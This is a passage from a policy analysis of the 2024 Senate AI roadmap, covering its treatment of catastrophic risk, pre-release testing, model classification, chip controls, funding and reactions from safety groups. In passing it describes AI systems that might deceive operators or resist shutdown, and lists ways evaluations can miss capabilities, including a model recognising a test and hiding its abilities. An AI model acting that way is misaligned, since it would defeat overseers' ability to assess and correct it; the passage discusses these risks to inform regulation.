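| Power to stop a system | Bourgon, Bengio, Russell | Orders to halt development, an off-switch for the regulator, removal from the market |
| Liability | Bourgon, Tegmark, Arnold | Clearer rules on when developers pay for harm |
| A new agency | Bourgon, Tegmark | A federal office or authority for advanced AI |
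| Chip controls | Bourgon, Bengio, Tegmark | A registry of chips and tighter export controls (Bourgon), government knowledge of where the hardware is (Bengio), registration of large purchases and leases (Tegmark) |
| Research money | Bourgon, Bengio, Tegmark, Ng | Funds for evaluation methods, safety research, non-profit laboratories, or estimates of risk |
| Transparency | Data & Society, Ng | Enforceable disclosure as part of wider civil rights rules (Data & Society), access for researchers and journalists to data from large platforms (Ng) |

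## What the roadmap says about catastrophic risk

Within a month of the roadmap's publication, the newspaper Roll Call ran two articles saying the senators had avoided the subject. *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that they "made no mention of extinction risks". Three weeks later, *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) said they had "largely sidestepped" the threat to humanity and mentioned existential risks "just once".

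Both claims are correct as word counts. The blogger Zvi, in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, also went through the document line by line and found "existential" and "catastrophic" once each, "extinction" nowhere, and no reference in any form to people losing control of AI. The main terms appear in these places:

| Term | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
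| Doomsday scenarios | 1 (introduction) | 1 (summary of the eighth forum) |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 1 (summary of the eighth forum) |
| Existential | 0 | 1 (summary of the eighth forum) |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of human control | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0 |
| AGI | 6 (national security) | 0 |
| Bioweapon or bioweapons | 2 (national security) | 0 |
| Frontier | 1 (national security) | 0 |

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group used "catastrophic" and "existential" together in one sentence, which described how much the guests at the eighth forum disagreed. The senators never used either word to state their own views. They described their own worries in the introduction, using the phrase "doomsday scenarios".

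But word counts are a poor guide to content, because the senators discussed several extreme risks under other names. They wrote that AI could make bioweapons more dangerous, asked committees to estimate the risks of AGI, and suggested that the government might one day have to treat some AI systems as state secrets. Critics with other concerns also counted words. According to Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, George Washington University law professor Spencer Overton found "bias" only three times, twice in the appendix.

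The roadmap does not address loss of control, however. The senators came closest when they asked committees to consider best practices for keeping a "human in the loop" on some high-impact tasks, and to assess whether to write parts of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law. Both requests are about which decisions people should hand over to machines, and don't cover the risk Bourgon, Russell and Bengio had described to the senators, that a system might deceive its operators or resist being switched off.

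The roadmap therefore drew praise from people who disagreed about existential risk. *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (Tegmark, 2024) welcomed the senators' recognition of the risks from AGI. *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap* (Londoño, 2024), written for a free-market taxpayers' group, praised them for stepping away from the existential risk narrative.

### The eighth forum under a new name

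The day before the eighth forum, Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) still listed the forum under its original title. On the morning of the forum, Schumer told the Senate that it would cover how to guard against "AI doomsday scenarios" (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*). In the roadmap, the senators called it "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" and did not explain the change.

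The new title dropped "alignment" as well as "doomsday". Schumer's June 2023 list, which Miller reproduced, had also included the topic "Transparency, explainability, and alignment", but that forum's final title had intellectual property and copyright in place of alignment. Most people who fear losing control of AI consider alignment the central technical problem, yet the roadmap does not use the term.

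The summary of the eighth forum also differs from what Schumer said at the end of it. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) lists four points on which he thought everyone could agree. First, AI could do great good or great harm. Second, competition from open-source developers could make AI safer, provided the leading companies also became more open. Third, Congress had to "create and enforce guardrails" so that unscrupulous companies would not start a race to the bottom, and he applied this to long-term risks as well as to bias and misinformation. Fourth, research on alignment was "key to decreasing existential risk", and the federal government had a role in making it happen quickly.

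In the roadmap's 147-word summary, the senators kept the need for more research but left out alignment and enforcement. The word "guardrails" appears three times in the document, twice about health care and once in the summary of the first forum.

Schumer may have overstated the agreement, since Ng and Casado had both written against burdensome rules for developers. It would have been fair to leave enforcement out of a list of agreed points. But the roadmap mentions the "several participants" who wanted Congress to stay focused on present harms, and not the guests who wanted legal controls on developers.

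### Testing, and who sets the standard

The section called "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" consists of one paragraph and six requests to committees. In the paragraph, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards".

How much this would prevent depends on the standards, and the senators did not say who should write them or how strict they should be. Kaplan and Mądry had told them about two company policies, each with its own thresholds. If the industry's standard is whatever most companies already do, most systems will meet it. Zvi raised three doubts: whether companies would comply, whether the industry would adopt standards strict enough to prevent a disaster, and what would happen if the harm began before release. Bengio also worried about the last of these. Even if a company never releases a dangerous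 model, someone could steal it, or it could do damage during a test.

Frazier (2024) wrote in *The Road to Regulating AI* that the group "insists on" detailed testing, but the senators only encouraged it in the roadmap.

### Rules based on what a model can do

The senators described several proposals for deciding which AI systems need special rules. Some would classify systems by technical size, such as the computing power used in training or the number of parameters (the model's weights), and others by how the systems are used. The senators preferred a regime that "focuses on the capabilities of AI systems".

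The choice matters for catastrophic risk. Suppose a company trains a fairly small model and sells it as a tutor for biology students, but the model can also talk a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. A rule based on size would miss the model, and a rule based on use would miss it because education sounds harmless. A rule based on capabilities would catch it if someone tested for that ability. A size rule would also needlessly burden the developer of a very large model that can only forecast the weather.

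Such a regime would need a list of dangerous abilities, a test for each, a score that counts as dangerous, and duties for any company whose model reaches that score. The senators' request moved away from Ng's preference for regulating applications. Zvi called this "very good news", since a developer can always claim it has a harmless use in mind. Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, told Frazier she liked the focus on specific capabilities instead of "proxies for capabilities such as compute power".

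Hopkins's praise applies to only part of the roadmap. The senators also asked committees to explore "proxy metrics that may be used in the interim" wherever tests cannot measure capabilities directly. Compute is the obvious proxy, so Congress could adopt the kind of threshold Bengio wanted and still follow the roadmap, at least until the tests improved.

That could take a long time, because tests can go wrong in two ways. A model may look more capable than it is, for example because its training data included the test questions. Zvi thought that developers could mostly solve this by keeping the questions secret. It is worse when a model looks less capable than it is, and he listed more than a dozen ways this could happen:

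- The testers write poor instructions, or do not give the model tools that a determined user would.
- A little extra training after the test brings out the ability.
- The developer has trained away the narrow skill that the test measures but left the broader one intact.
- The model recognises the test and hides what it can do.
- The model does the damage during training, before anyone tests it.

A bad test result is therefore good evidence of danger, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety. Casagrande's team had dealt with a simple version of the problem by repeating its questions. The senators partly acknowledged the problem when they wrote that both models and testing methods would "change and grow over time". They wanted the regime to follow the latest research, allow regular updates, protect companies' proprietary information, and leave room for continued innovation. Congress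 could provide for updates by letting an agency revise the tests, but the senators did not name one.

The roadmap also asked committees to consider short-, medium- and long-term risks. This wording allows for the dangers Bourgon described but gives them no priority. Zvi objected that naming every time horizon put off the hard work of choosing among them.

### When to require a test before release

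In one sentence, the senators asked committees to "develop an analytical framework" setting out when the government should require an evaluation before a model's release. This was the closest they came to what Bourgon, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had asked for, because they accepted that a legal requirement could sometimes be justified.

But the framework would settle only when a test is necessary. A working rule also has to specify who runs the test, which Zvi pointed out could be the developer, an outside auditor or the government. Self-testing is cheap, and a developer knows its own model best, but it loses money if the model fails. The rule would also have to specify what happens after a failure. Russell had proposed that regulators take the system off the market. If a developer could release a model that failed the test, the rule would inform the public without protecting it.

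The senators were somewhat firmer about uses of AI. In the section on high-impact uses, which mainly covers areas like housing, finance and health care, they wrote that committees should, "if necessary", place requirements such as testing on risky uses. They asked committees to consider banning social scoring, in which a government uses AI to rate its citizens, and to review whether other uses should be "extremely limited or banned". They did not mention limiting which systems companies may build, the restriction Bourgon most wanted.

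### Open models, shared warnings and security

Another request was to "investigate the policy implications" of different ways of releasing a model. With a closed model, customers send questions to the company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can't do any of this once people have downloaded it. The senators noted that there are many options in between. For example, a company might share the weights only with approved researchers.

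IBM was the best-known company on the open side. Roll Call reported that Chris Padilla, its vice president for government affairs, told reporters that a large community of developers could find dangers in an AI system better than a company checking its own product. He and a colleague compared this to Linux, the open-source operating system. The argument is strong for ordinary faults, because once someone finds a flaw, everyone can install the fix. It is weaker for dangerous knowledge. If outsiders discover that a published model can help someone make a virus, people who have already downloaded it have no reason to install a safer version, and anyone with bad intentions has reason to keep the original. The senators took no position in the debate over openness.

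The senators also asked committees to explore whether AI needs an Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks, power companies and other industries already have such centres. When one member discovers an attack, it tells the centre, which warns the others. An AI centre would connect companies with the federal government "to support monitoring of AI risks". If one laboratory found a trick that made its model give out weapons advice, its competitors could check their own models for the same weakness within days. But the centre would rely on companies to report their own problems, and a company may not want its rivals or the government to know about them. Zvi argued that competing laboratories also need to be able to talk about safety without fear of an antitrust case, a problem the senators did not address.

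A longer request covers testing and security. It includes red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), isolated environments for experiments, auditing standards, bug bounties, and standards for physical and cyber security. Security matters because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the safeguards on the company's servers. Tegmark had asked for mandatory cybersecurity standards, while the senators wanted committees to support developing standards. RAND researchers studied seven security regimes in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They described choosing between these approaches as difficult because competition makes it doubtful that voluntary commitments are enough, but very strict requirements could hold back innovation and keep out small firms.

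The senators suggested using federal purchasing to support this work. Even without a new regulator, an agency can refuse to buy an AI system that has not passed a particular test. This gives companies that want government contracts a reason to test, but it doesn't affect other companies.

The last of the six requests was for legislation to advance research on the risks of AI capabilities, including ways to help developers and users recognise and manage those risks. Alignment research would most naturally belong under this request.

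### The national security section

The roadmap's most far-reaching ideas are in the national security section. There the senators asked committees to define AGI with the help of experts, assess how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and develop "an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis". They acknowledged great uncertainty and wrote that people do not agree on what AGI means or on how to tell when someone has built it.

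The definition matters because a court or an agency must be able to recognise AGI before a law can apply to it. The estimate of risk matters, as Ng's calculation did, because a very small chance of an enormous disaster can justify as much precaution as a large chance of a modest one. A committee therefore needs to know both how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Omaar had asked for much of this in December, although she wanted a permanent institute with expert staff to do it. Senate committees have small staffs and many other duties, and the senators set no deadline. They also asked committees to consider a law to ensure that the intelligence agencies keep monitoring other countries' progress towards AGI.

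**Classifying AI systems.** In the roadmap's strongest measure, the senators asked committees for a framework to determine when an AI system, if an adversary acquired it, would pose "such a grave risk to national security" that the government should consider it classified. They mentioned the Department of Energy's treatment of Restricted Data as a model.

Restricted Data is the legal term for secrets about nuclear weapons and nuclear material. Congress created the category in 1946, when it moved the atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission. The government normally classifies information that it produced or controls. But the law on Restricted Data covers "all data" (quoted in *Restricted Data* on Kris Yotam's wiki) on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has declassified. Many people read this to mean that such information is "born classified",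 even if a private citizen works it out alone. The government has tested its power to block publication in court only once, in 1979, when it stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar material.

The existing law may already affect some AI companies. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the answer together from public sources. The senators' idea goes much further because the model itself could be secret and the danger would not have to be nuclear. A company might train a model with its own money and then learn that its staff needed security clearances, the weights had to stay in a guarded facility, and it could not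 sell the model to the public.

Classifying a model would be the best available protection against theft, and it would rule out open release. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because the model could still pursue goals its developers never intended, and fewer outsiders could notice. Secrecy would also make it easier to hide the abuse of power that Bengio feared from a single dominant laboratory.

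The roadmap also encourages the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Energy to work with developers to prevent frontier models from revealing or reconstructing classified information. Zvi saw a practical obstacle, since the government would hardly want to give OpenAI or Google a list of everything that must be kept out of their models.

**Export controls on models.** The senators asked for a framework to determine "when, or if, export controls should be placed on powerful AI systems". Export controls require exporters to get the government's permission before sending certain sensitive goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, runs this system for semiconductors and many other technologies.

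Hopkins told Frazier that she was "really encouraged" by this part of the roadmap. Controls on models would be harder to enforce than controls on machines, because a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. They would also affect open release, since posting weights online makes them available in every country at once. For controls on the most powerful models to work, Congress would probably have to stop companies from publishing the weights. The senators asked about open release and export controls in separate sections and did not connect the two.

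**Security features on chips.** Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. The senators asked committees to make sure BIS actively manages these technologies and to investigate whether it needs new powers. They specifically mentioned "on-chip security mechanisms for high-end AI chips" as an option.

Such a mechanism would be built into the chip or the software that runs on it, and the senators asked only whether it was feasible. It might let the chip report its approximate location, which would help inspectors find smuggled chips, or make the chip stop working unless its owner renewed a licence. More ambitious versions might log large training runs. Bourgon had asked for a registry of advanced chips and for research into verifying whether someone is using a computing cluster to develop AI, and this technology could help with both. However, it would not be in chips that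 companies have already sold, and a skilled owner might be able to disable it. Foreign customers might also refuse to buy chips that an American agency could switch off.

In the national security section, the senators wrote that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons", their plainest statement that AI could contribute to mass casualties. They encouraged committees to consider the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, including those on preventing adversaries from "procuring necessary capabilities" for an AI-enhanced bioweapon programme.

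The wording suggests a hostile government with a weapons programme. Casagrande had studied a different danger, a chatbot that helps anyone who asks. Trade restrictions can slow a government that is buying laboratory equipment, but they do little about a small group in the United States with ordinary supplies and a chatbot. Dealing with such a group would require testing the models, so the risk section's request for a framework on pre-deployment evaluation matters more. Hopkins also thought the senators had missed an opportunity to encourage Congress to clarify who is liable when a model has certain biological capabilities. In the section on liability, they had only asked committees to consider whether new or clearer standards were needed for harm to consumers.

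Apart from the requests on AGI, most of these measures would keep American technology away from foreign rivals. The senators did not return to Schumer's question about whether other countries would hold back on AGI if the United States did. They asked committees to make sure that federal agencies can work with allies on "bilateral and multilateral agreements on AI", which could cover limits on dangerous systems or common technical standards. They also suggested international research institutes with friendly countries, an idea loosely similar to the non-profit laboratories that Bengio had proposed.

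### Space and money

The roadmap's section on supporting innovation has about 1,320 words, roughly three times as many as the section on AI risks, which has about 420. The national security section has about 990, of which some 360 deal with AGI, bioweapons, chips, export controls and classification. The risk section and those 360 words together come to about 780, still far fewer than the innovation section has, and some of the risk section would apply equally to ordinary faults in AI products. These are hand counts that exclude section headings.

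The roadmap has 87 words on AGI and 78 on the next item, which is about using AI to manage space debris. Length is a rough measure of importance, since a one-line request for classification could change the industry more than a page on loans for small businesses.

The innovation section also contains some of the most concrete help for people worried about catastrophe, in the form of spending priorities. The senators listed twelve civilian priorities and twelve for defence, as part of their call to raise civilian spending on AI to at least $32 billion a year. Five of the 24 bear directly on catastrophic risk:

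| Priority | Why it matters for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| AI work at NIST, including testing facilities and the US AI Safety Institute | Gives the government its own people and equipment to evaluate models |
| Staff, software and data analysis for BIS | Helps inspectors find illegal exports of chips |
| Test beds and model evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration | Lets people with access to weapons secrets check whether a model knows them |
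| Assessment and mitigation of CBRN threats that AI makes worse | Puts several departments to work on the danger that Casagrande studied |
| AI-assisted chemical and biological synthesis, with safeguards against dangerous materials and pathogens | Pays for the technology and for protection against its misuse |

Scientists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, can tell whether an AI model's answer about how to build a nuclear bomb is real or made up, because they know the secret information needed to check it. AI companies have no lawful way to check most of the answer themselves.

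The senators did not say how much money should go to any of the 24 priorities. The AI Safety Institute is in the same item as the rest of NIST's work on AI and money for a backlog of building maintenance. Zvi pointed out that Congress could follow the list and still put most of the money into semiconductors.

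## Why the roadmap placed no duty on anyone

The May 2024 roadmap did not change AI developers' legal duties. It records the shared views of four senators, and no court or agency has to follow it. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group never put it to a vote, either in the full Senate or in a committee. It was not a bill or a resolution, which records the opinion of the chamber that votes for it. It was also not a committee report, which explains a bill that the committee has approved and which judges sometimes read to find out what Congress meant.

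The senators wrote that they had found areas that "merit bipartisan consideration", and that their list was not "an exhaustive menu of policy proposals". They also backed all or part of six bills already before the Senate. These covered shared computing power for researchers (the CREATE AI Act), prize-style research challenges (two bills), small-business loans, statistics on automation, and gaps in financial regulation. None of the parts they backed would require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities.

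### Encourage, consider, explore

In the main text, the senators "encourage" someone to do something 47 times, "support" something nine times and "urge" once, when they ask committees to keep watching how quickly the government processes security clearances for people who work on AI. They never use "shall", the word Congress usually uses to impose a duty. They use "must" twice, once about testing the AI systems that the federal government buys and once about putting patients first in health legislation.

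They used "encourage" for weak and strong requests alike, so the verb that comes after it is more informative. This table sorts their requests to committees by that second verb:

| What the senators asked committees to do | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consider | 19 | A ban on social scoring |
| Explore | 8 | Whether AI needs a centre for sharing warnings |
| Review, investigate, evaluate or assess | 9 | How open and closed models differ |
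| Develop a framework | 3 | When to require testing before release |
| Develop legislation | 10 | Training for workers |

About twenty more requests begin with verbs such as "continue", "support" and "ensure". (These are hand counts, and a few requests could go in another row.)

A committee could satisfy any of the 36 requests in the first three rows by discussing the subject and deciding to do nothing. The ten requests for legislation are stronger. They concern public-private partnerships, worker training, standards for critical infrastructure, the data that financial firms use in their models, child sexual abuse material, research on managing AI's risks, cyber operations, military recruitment, international research institutes and drug trafficking. Only the request about research on AI's risks applies to dangerous models in general, and it would fund research without restricting anyone.

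In the roadmap, the senators made four requests directly to companies, none of them legally binding. Three concern labelling AI-generated content or limiting false election material, and the fourth is for companies to test their systems and hold back any that fall short of industry standards.

### From a sentence to a duty

In the sentence about testing before release, the senators asked committees to specify "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" of that kind. Before any developer had to test a model as a result, a good deal would have to happen:

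1. A committee takes up the request. The senators addressed it to "the relevant committees" without naming any, so each could wait for another.
2. The committee writes the framework, which binds nobody.
3. A senator turns the framework into a bill that defines the models it covers, who tests them, what counts as a failure and what the penalty is.
4. The bill gets through the committee, the full Senate and the House, and the president signs it.
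5. Congress appropriates money for the agency in charge, which needs staff who can test AI models.
6. The agency proposes detailed rules, takes comments from the public, publishes a final version and defends it if companies sue.
7. A company develops a model that the rules cover.

On 15 May no committee had taken the first step in response to the roadmap. Bills expire when a Congress ends, and the 118th Congress had less than eight months left. A bill still at step 4 in January 2025 would have to return to step 3.

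Any senator could have introduced a testing bill immediately, because the law did not require the framework in step 2 to come first. By asking for the framework, the senators recommended a study before legislation. They had a reason to, since a badly written rule could miss a dangerous model and burden a harmless one. But they set no deadline for the study, and a committee could drop the subject without explaining why.

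### The $32 billion

The roadmap's firmest request is for money. The senators wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel from industry and academia that advised the president and Congress and published its conclusions in 2021. According to FedScoop, a news site on government technology, the commission's proposal would have doubled federal spending on research and development at the time. This must refer to AI research, because the whole federal research budget was already several times larger than $32 billion.

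The figure was therefore three years old and predated ChatGPT, although the guests at the second forum had backed it.

The roadmap called for $32 billion "per year" and set no deadline beyond "as soon as possible". An NPR story published by LAist gave the goal as $32 billion by 2026 and said this matched the commission's report. On the Senate floor, Schumer described the goal as a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding", which sounds like a single payment rather than an annual one.

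The senators proposed two sources of funding, the ordinary yearly budget and an emergency appropriation to cover the gap between current spending and the target. The emergency appropriation had an advantage, because Congress had capped ordinary spending for 2024 and 2025 and emergency money does not count against such caps. For defence, the senators gave no figure and asked for whatever the threats and opportunities required.

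The roadmap's call for AI investment was also only a request. The senators encouraged the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee to "continue assessing how to handle" the need for investment. The committee could appropriate less for AI than the roadmap called for, or nothing.

Still, the request for money was much more developed than the request about testing. It had an amount, a named committee (the only one named in the main text), a list of priorities and a type of law that could include the funding. In *Senate AI group punts on regulation*, a column in Fortune, Lazzaro (2024) complained that the senators had apparently decided that billions of dollars in spending was urgent but regulation could wait. The difference may arise because people can agree to pay for research while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, as Bengio and Ng did. That disagreement makes it harder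 to agree on a licence, because its terms depend on the danger.

### Why the senators settled for requests

The senators published the final text but no account of how they negotiated it. Schumer gave some explanations for its mildness, and reporters, lawyers or later readers have inferred others from the circumstances.

The best-documented explanation is that Schumer meant from the beginning to leave lawmaking to the committees. He said so when he announced the forums in June 2023. In September he told the guests at the first forum that "we will rely on our committees to lead the way", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. The next month he said that the group was working to "supplement" the committees, as Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* records. He said all this before anyone could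 know what the forums would produce, so he did not invent the explanation afterwards.

This explains who would write the laws, but not why the senators asked the committees for so little. They could have left the drafting to a committee and still asked it for a licensing bill, just as they asked for a bill on child sexual abuse material.

The most likely reason is that the senators wanted consensus. They wrote that the roadmap identified "areas of consensus", and Schumer told the Senate that working with both parties meant compromise, but that "getting nothing done is a worse alternative". Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Schumer who had become a lobbyist at the law firm Akin, told the Washington Post that the goal had been to satisfy "80 percent of stakeholders in the middle of this conversation" while leaving room for further discussion, according to Akin's *Reggie Babin Discusses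 AI Roadmap with POLITICO Tech and Washington Post* (2024). He thought the senators had achieved this.

Babin did not say who made up the other 20 per cent. If the middle was everyone who could accept research money and further study, Bourgon and Casado were both outside it, at opposite ends. Aiming for the middle favours requests that few people strongly oppose, and almost any binding rule on developers has strong opponents. But Babin spoke as a former aide, and his remark does not show that the four senators judged proposals that way when they drafted the text.

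Any claim that one of the four senators resisted binding rules is an inference. In April 2024, Young and three other senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. MeriTalk's *Senate AI Action Targets Risks, Private Sector Help* reported that the bill would formally establish the AI Safety Institute to develop "voluntary guidelines and standards" with companies and agencies. That suggests Young would readily support voluntary standards, but it does not prove that he blocked anything stronger. Party alone is a poor explanation for any resistance, because three other Republican senators had backed proposals for licensing AI models.

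Schumer also blamed the speed of the technology. "It's very hard to do regulations because AI is changing too quickly," he told the New York Times, as quoted by Lazzaro, adding that the senators had not wanted to rush. A year earlier he had cited the same speed to argue for moving faster than hearings allow, and on the day of the roadmap he told the Senate that "the longer we wait, the bigger the gap becomes". Rapid change is a good reason to keep exact numbers and tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no duty at all, since Congress can create the duty and let an agency update the details.

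Competition with China had a clearer effect on the roadmap's request for money than on its lack of rules. At the first forum, Schumer warned that adversaries "like China" were investing heavily and that the United States could fall behind. At the press conference for the roadmap he spoke of "outcompeting China", Lazzaro reported, and on the Senate floor he said that Young and Rounds had been eloquent about the need to spend. Some readers infer that the same fear kept rules off American companies. There is some support for this in the text, since the senators wanted any risk regime to allow "continued AI innovation in the U.S.". But they also cited the Chinese Communist Party's use of social scoring as a reason to consider banning it at home, so the rivalry did not always make them less willing to consider rules.

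None of the four senators gave the election as a reason, and Schumer said he hoped to pass bills before the end of the year. ABC17 News' *Chuck Schumer and bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to control AI* reported that policy analysts and some congressional aides doubted that Congress could pass significant AI regulation in an election year. Steptoe's *Sen. Schumer and Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Unveil AI Roadmap*, a law firm's briefing, said that AI provisions would be harder to pass as part of a larger bill because they could become a "poison pill" in packages Congress had carefully negotiated on other subjects. These are good reasons to doubt that a strong bill would have passed in 2024, but they do not show that the senators weakened the roadmap for that reason.

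### Three proposals that would have bound developers

By then, two groups of senators had published frameworks (short outlines of a future law), and an advocacy group had drafted a complete bill. Unlike the roadmap, each proposal specified which models its rules would cover, what duty they would impose and who would enforce them.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Register and get a licence, which depends on risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting of incidents | A new independent oversight body, perhaps alongside state attorneys general, and lawsuits by people who suffer harm |
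| Romney, Reed, Moran and King, April 2024 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | Give notice before training, build in safeguards, protect the model from theft, and pass an evaluation to get a licence before release | A coordinating body, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency |
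| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 | Systems in the higher risk classes that the draft defines | Get a permit and report high-performance AI hardware | A new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with emergency powers |

Blumenthal and Hawley proposed the broadest rules. In AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) dates their framework to 7 September 2023, six days before the first forum. The framework names GPT-4 as an example, so it would have covered models already on sale. The outline from Senator Blumenthal's office also addresses present harms, such as civil rights violations and fake intimate images, so it could appeal to both safety advocates and civil rights and accountability groups. The senators wanted to clarify that Section 230 does not shield AI companies from lawsuits, and to impose strict conflict-of-interest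 rules on the regulator's staff to prevent industry capture.

The definitions were too vague for a company to tell whether its own model was "sophisticated". The Center for AI Policy, which broadly approved of the framework, wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that the legal text would need specific criteria for deciding which systems required a licence.

Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a narrower and more exact threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model. They took the number from President Biden's executive order and wanted regular reviews to keep it appropriate, according to AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). A model also had to be either general-purpose or meant for one of the four dangerous fields. The sponsors said that only models "still yet to be developed" would qualify, so no company would have needed a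 licence for anything it was selling in April 2024.

The rules would apply at three stages. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. A developer would notify the regulator before it started training, and would need a tiered licence before release. A low-risk model could be released as open source, while a riskier one might be available only to customers the developer had vetted. Bengio had similarly asked for a regulator to decide on the release of weights.

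But the evaluation would cover "only" whether the developer had guarded against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. A model that deceived its operators or resisted being switched off could pass, as long as it did not help with any of these four. The framework therefore covered the danger that Casagrande had studied but not the one that most worried Bourgon.

Senator Jack Reed's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* shows that the four sponsors sent their framework to the leaders of the working group by letter and invited public comments until 17 May. Schumer and his colleagues published the roadmap two days before that deadline. In the main text they wrote that people had proposed "multiple potential risk regimes", but they named neither this framework nor the one from Blumenthal and Hawley. (AGORA marks the Romney framework as enacted,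 which is a mistake, since it was only a proposal.)

The Center for AI Policy made the most far-reaching proposal. Its *Release* (2024) describes a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would create a federal administration with power to intervene in an AI emergency. Bourgon had asked for a similar power, for officials to be able to order a company to stop. The draft also included civil and criminal penalties and whistleblower protections. *The Dawn of Regulation*, an unsigned summary, adds that it set extra requirements for "extremely high-concern" AI and let companies appeal permit decisions to a special board.

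The Center for AI Policy's draft *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) was a full legal text, while the two Senate frameworks were outlines. But an advocacy group cannot introduce a bill, so the center offered the text to congressional offices to use in whole or in part, and offered to help adapt it to each office's needs.

In May 2024 the working group had no finished licensing bill from other senators to endorse, as it had endorsed the CREATE AI Act. It could have endorsed the idea that both Senate frameworks shared, a federal licence for the most powerful models. The idea had support in both parties, since the six senators behind the frameworks were three Republicans, two Democrats and an independent. But they were only six of the hundred senators, and a cautious observer could reasonably conclude that there was no consensus yet. Some of the senators behind each framework later introduced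 bills of their own.

### The case for leaving it to committees

Schumer rejected the charge of delay, telling reporters, "We’re not kicking the ball down the road," according to The Hill. He called committee work "the next logical step". Frazier reported that Schumer told critics the roadmap was never meant to produce legislation and that he intended it to inform the committees.

The main advantage of this approach is that one hard subject does not delay the easy ones. For example, the Rules Committee marked up three election bills on the day the roadmap was released. The committee clearly had authority over them, the November election gave it a deadline, and it did not need a definition of AGI to proceed.

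Babin saw another benefit, which he called the most important on the podcast POLITICO Tech: committees would know what the majority leader considered important. A chair has little reason to spend months on a bill that the leader will never bring to the floor. But the roadmap has dozens of requests in similar wording, and the senators did not rank them. A chair could tell from it that Schumer cared about AI, but not whether he would give floor time to a testing bill before one on deepfakes. His influence also depended on the election, since, as Steptoe pointed out, he might be minority leader in the next Congress.

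Leaving legislation to committees works less well for frontier-model testing than for election rules, because no single committee has clear authority over testing. If Congress gave the job to the Department of Commerce, the Commerce Committee would oversee NIST's part and the Banking Committee would oversee the export-control bureau's. If it chose the Department of Energy, the Energy and Armed Services committees could both claim jurisdiction. The committees would have to agree on which agency would enforce the rules before they could be sure which of them should write the bill. The senators were better placed than any one chair to settle that question, but they left it open.

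## How safety advocates and others judged the roadmap

On 16 May 2024, the day after the roadmap came out, two groups that campaign on catastrophic risk gave opposite verdicts on it. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, said the senators had given the country a roadmap with "no destination". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute began his statement with the words "I applaud". Tegmark had attended the second of the nine forums, while nobody from Green-Lowe's group was on any of the attendance lists.

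### The safety groups' statements

In the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), Green-Lowe complained that after a year of listening sessions the Senate's leaders had drafted no law and had only urged Congress to analyse the risks. He accepted that a year earlier the country had needed to learn more about AI, and his group's model bill was partly meant to meet that need. He and the senators agreed that the government knew too little, but he wanted a permanent office to find out more, while they wanted committees to do it. He also reminded Schumer that in 2023 the senator had said the approach to AI "must be fast-moving".

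He overstated his case slightly. The senators had backed all or part of six existing bills, though none of the parts they backed dealt with dangerous models.

Tegmark wanted much the same thing as Green-Lowe. After praising the roadmap, he asked for "commonsense regulation" as soon as possible and said that the United States was already far behind Europe. He pointed out that OpenAI and Google had both released new models that week without meaningful oversight. He differed from Green-Lowe mainly in treating the roadmap as a step towards laws that would "rein in the AI arms race" between companies. The senators did ask committees to assess the risks of AGI, as he said, but his reading is generous because Schumer also presented their spending plan as a way to outcompete China.

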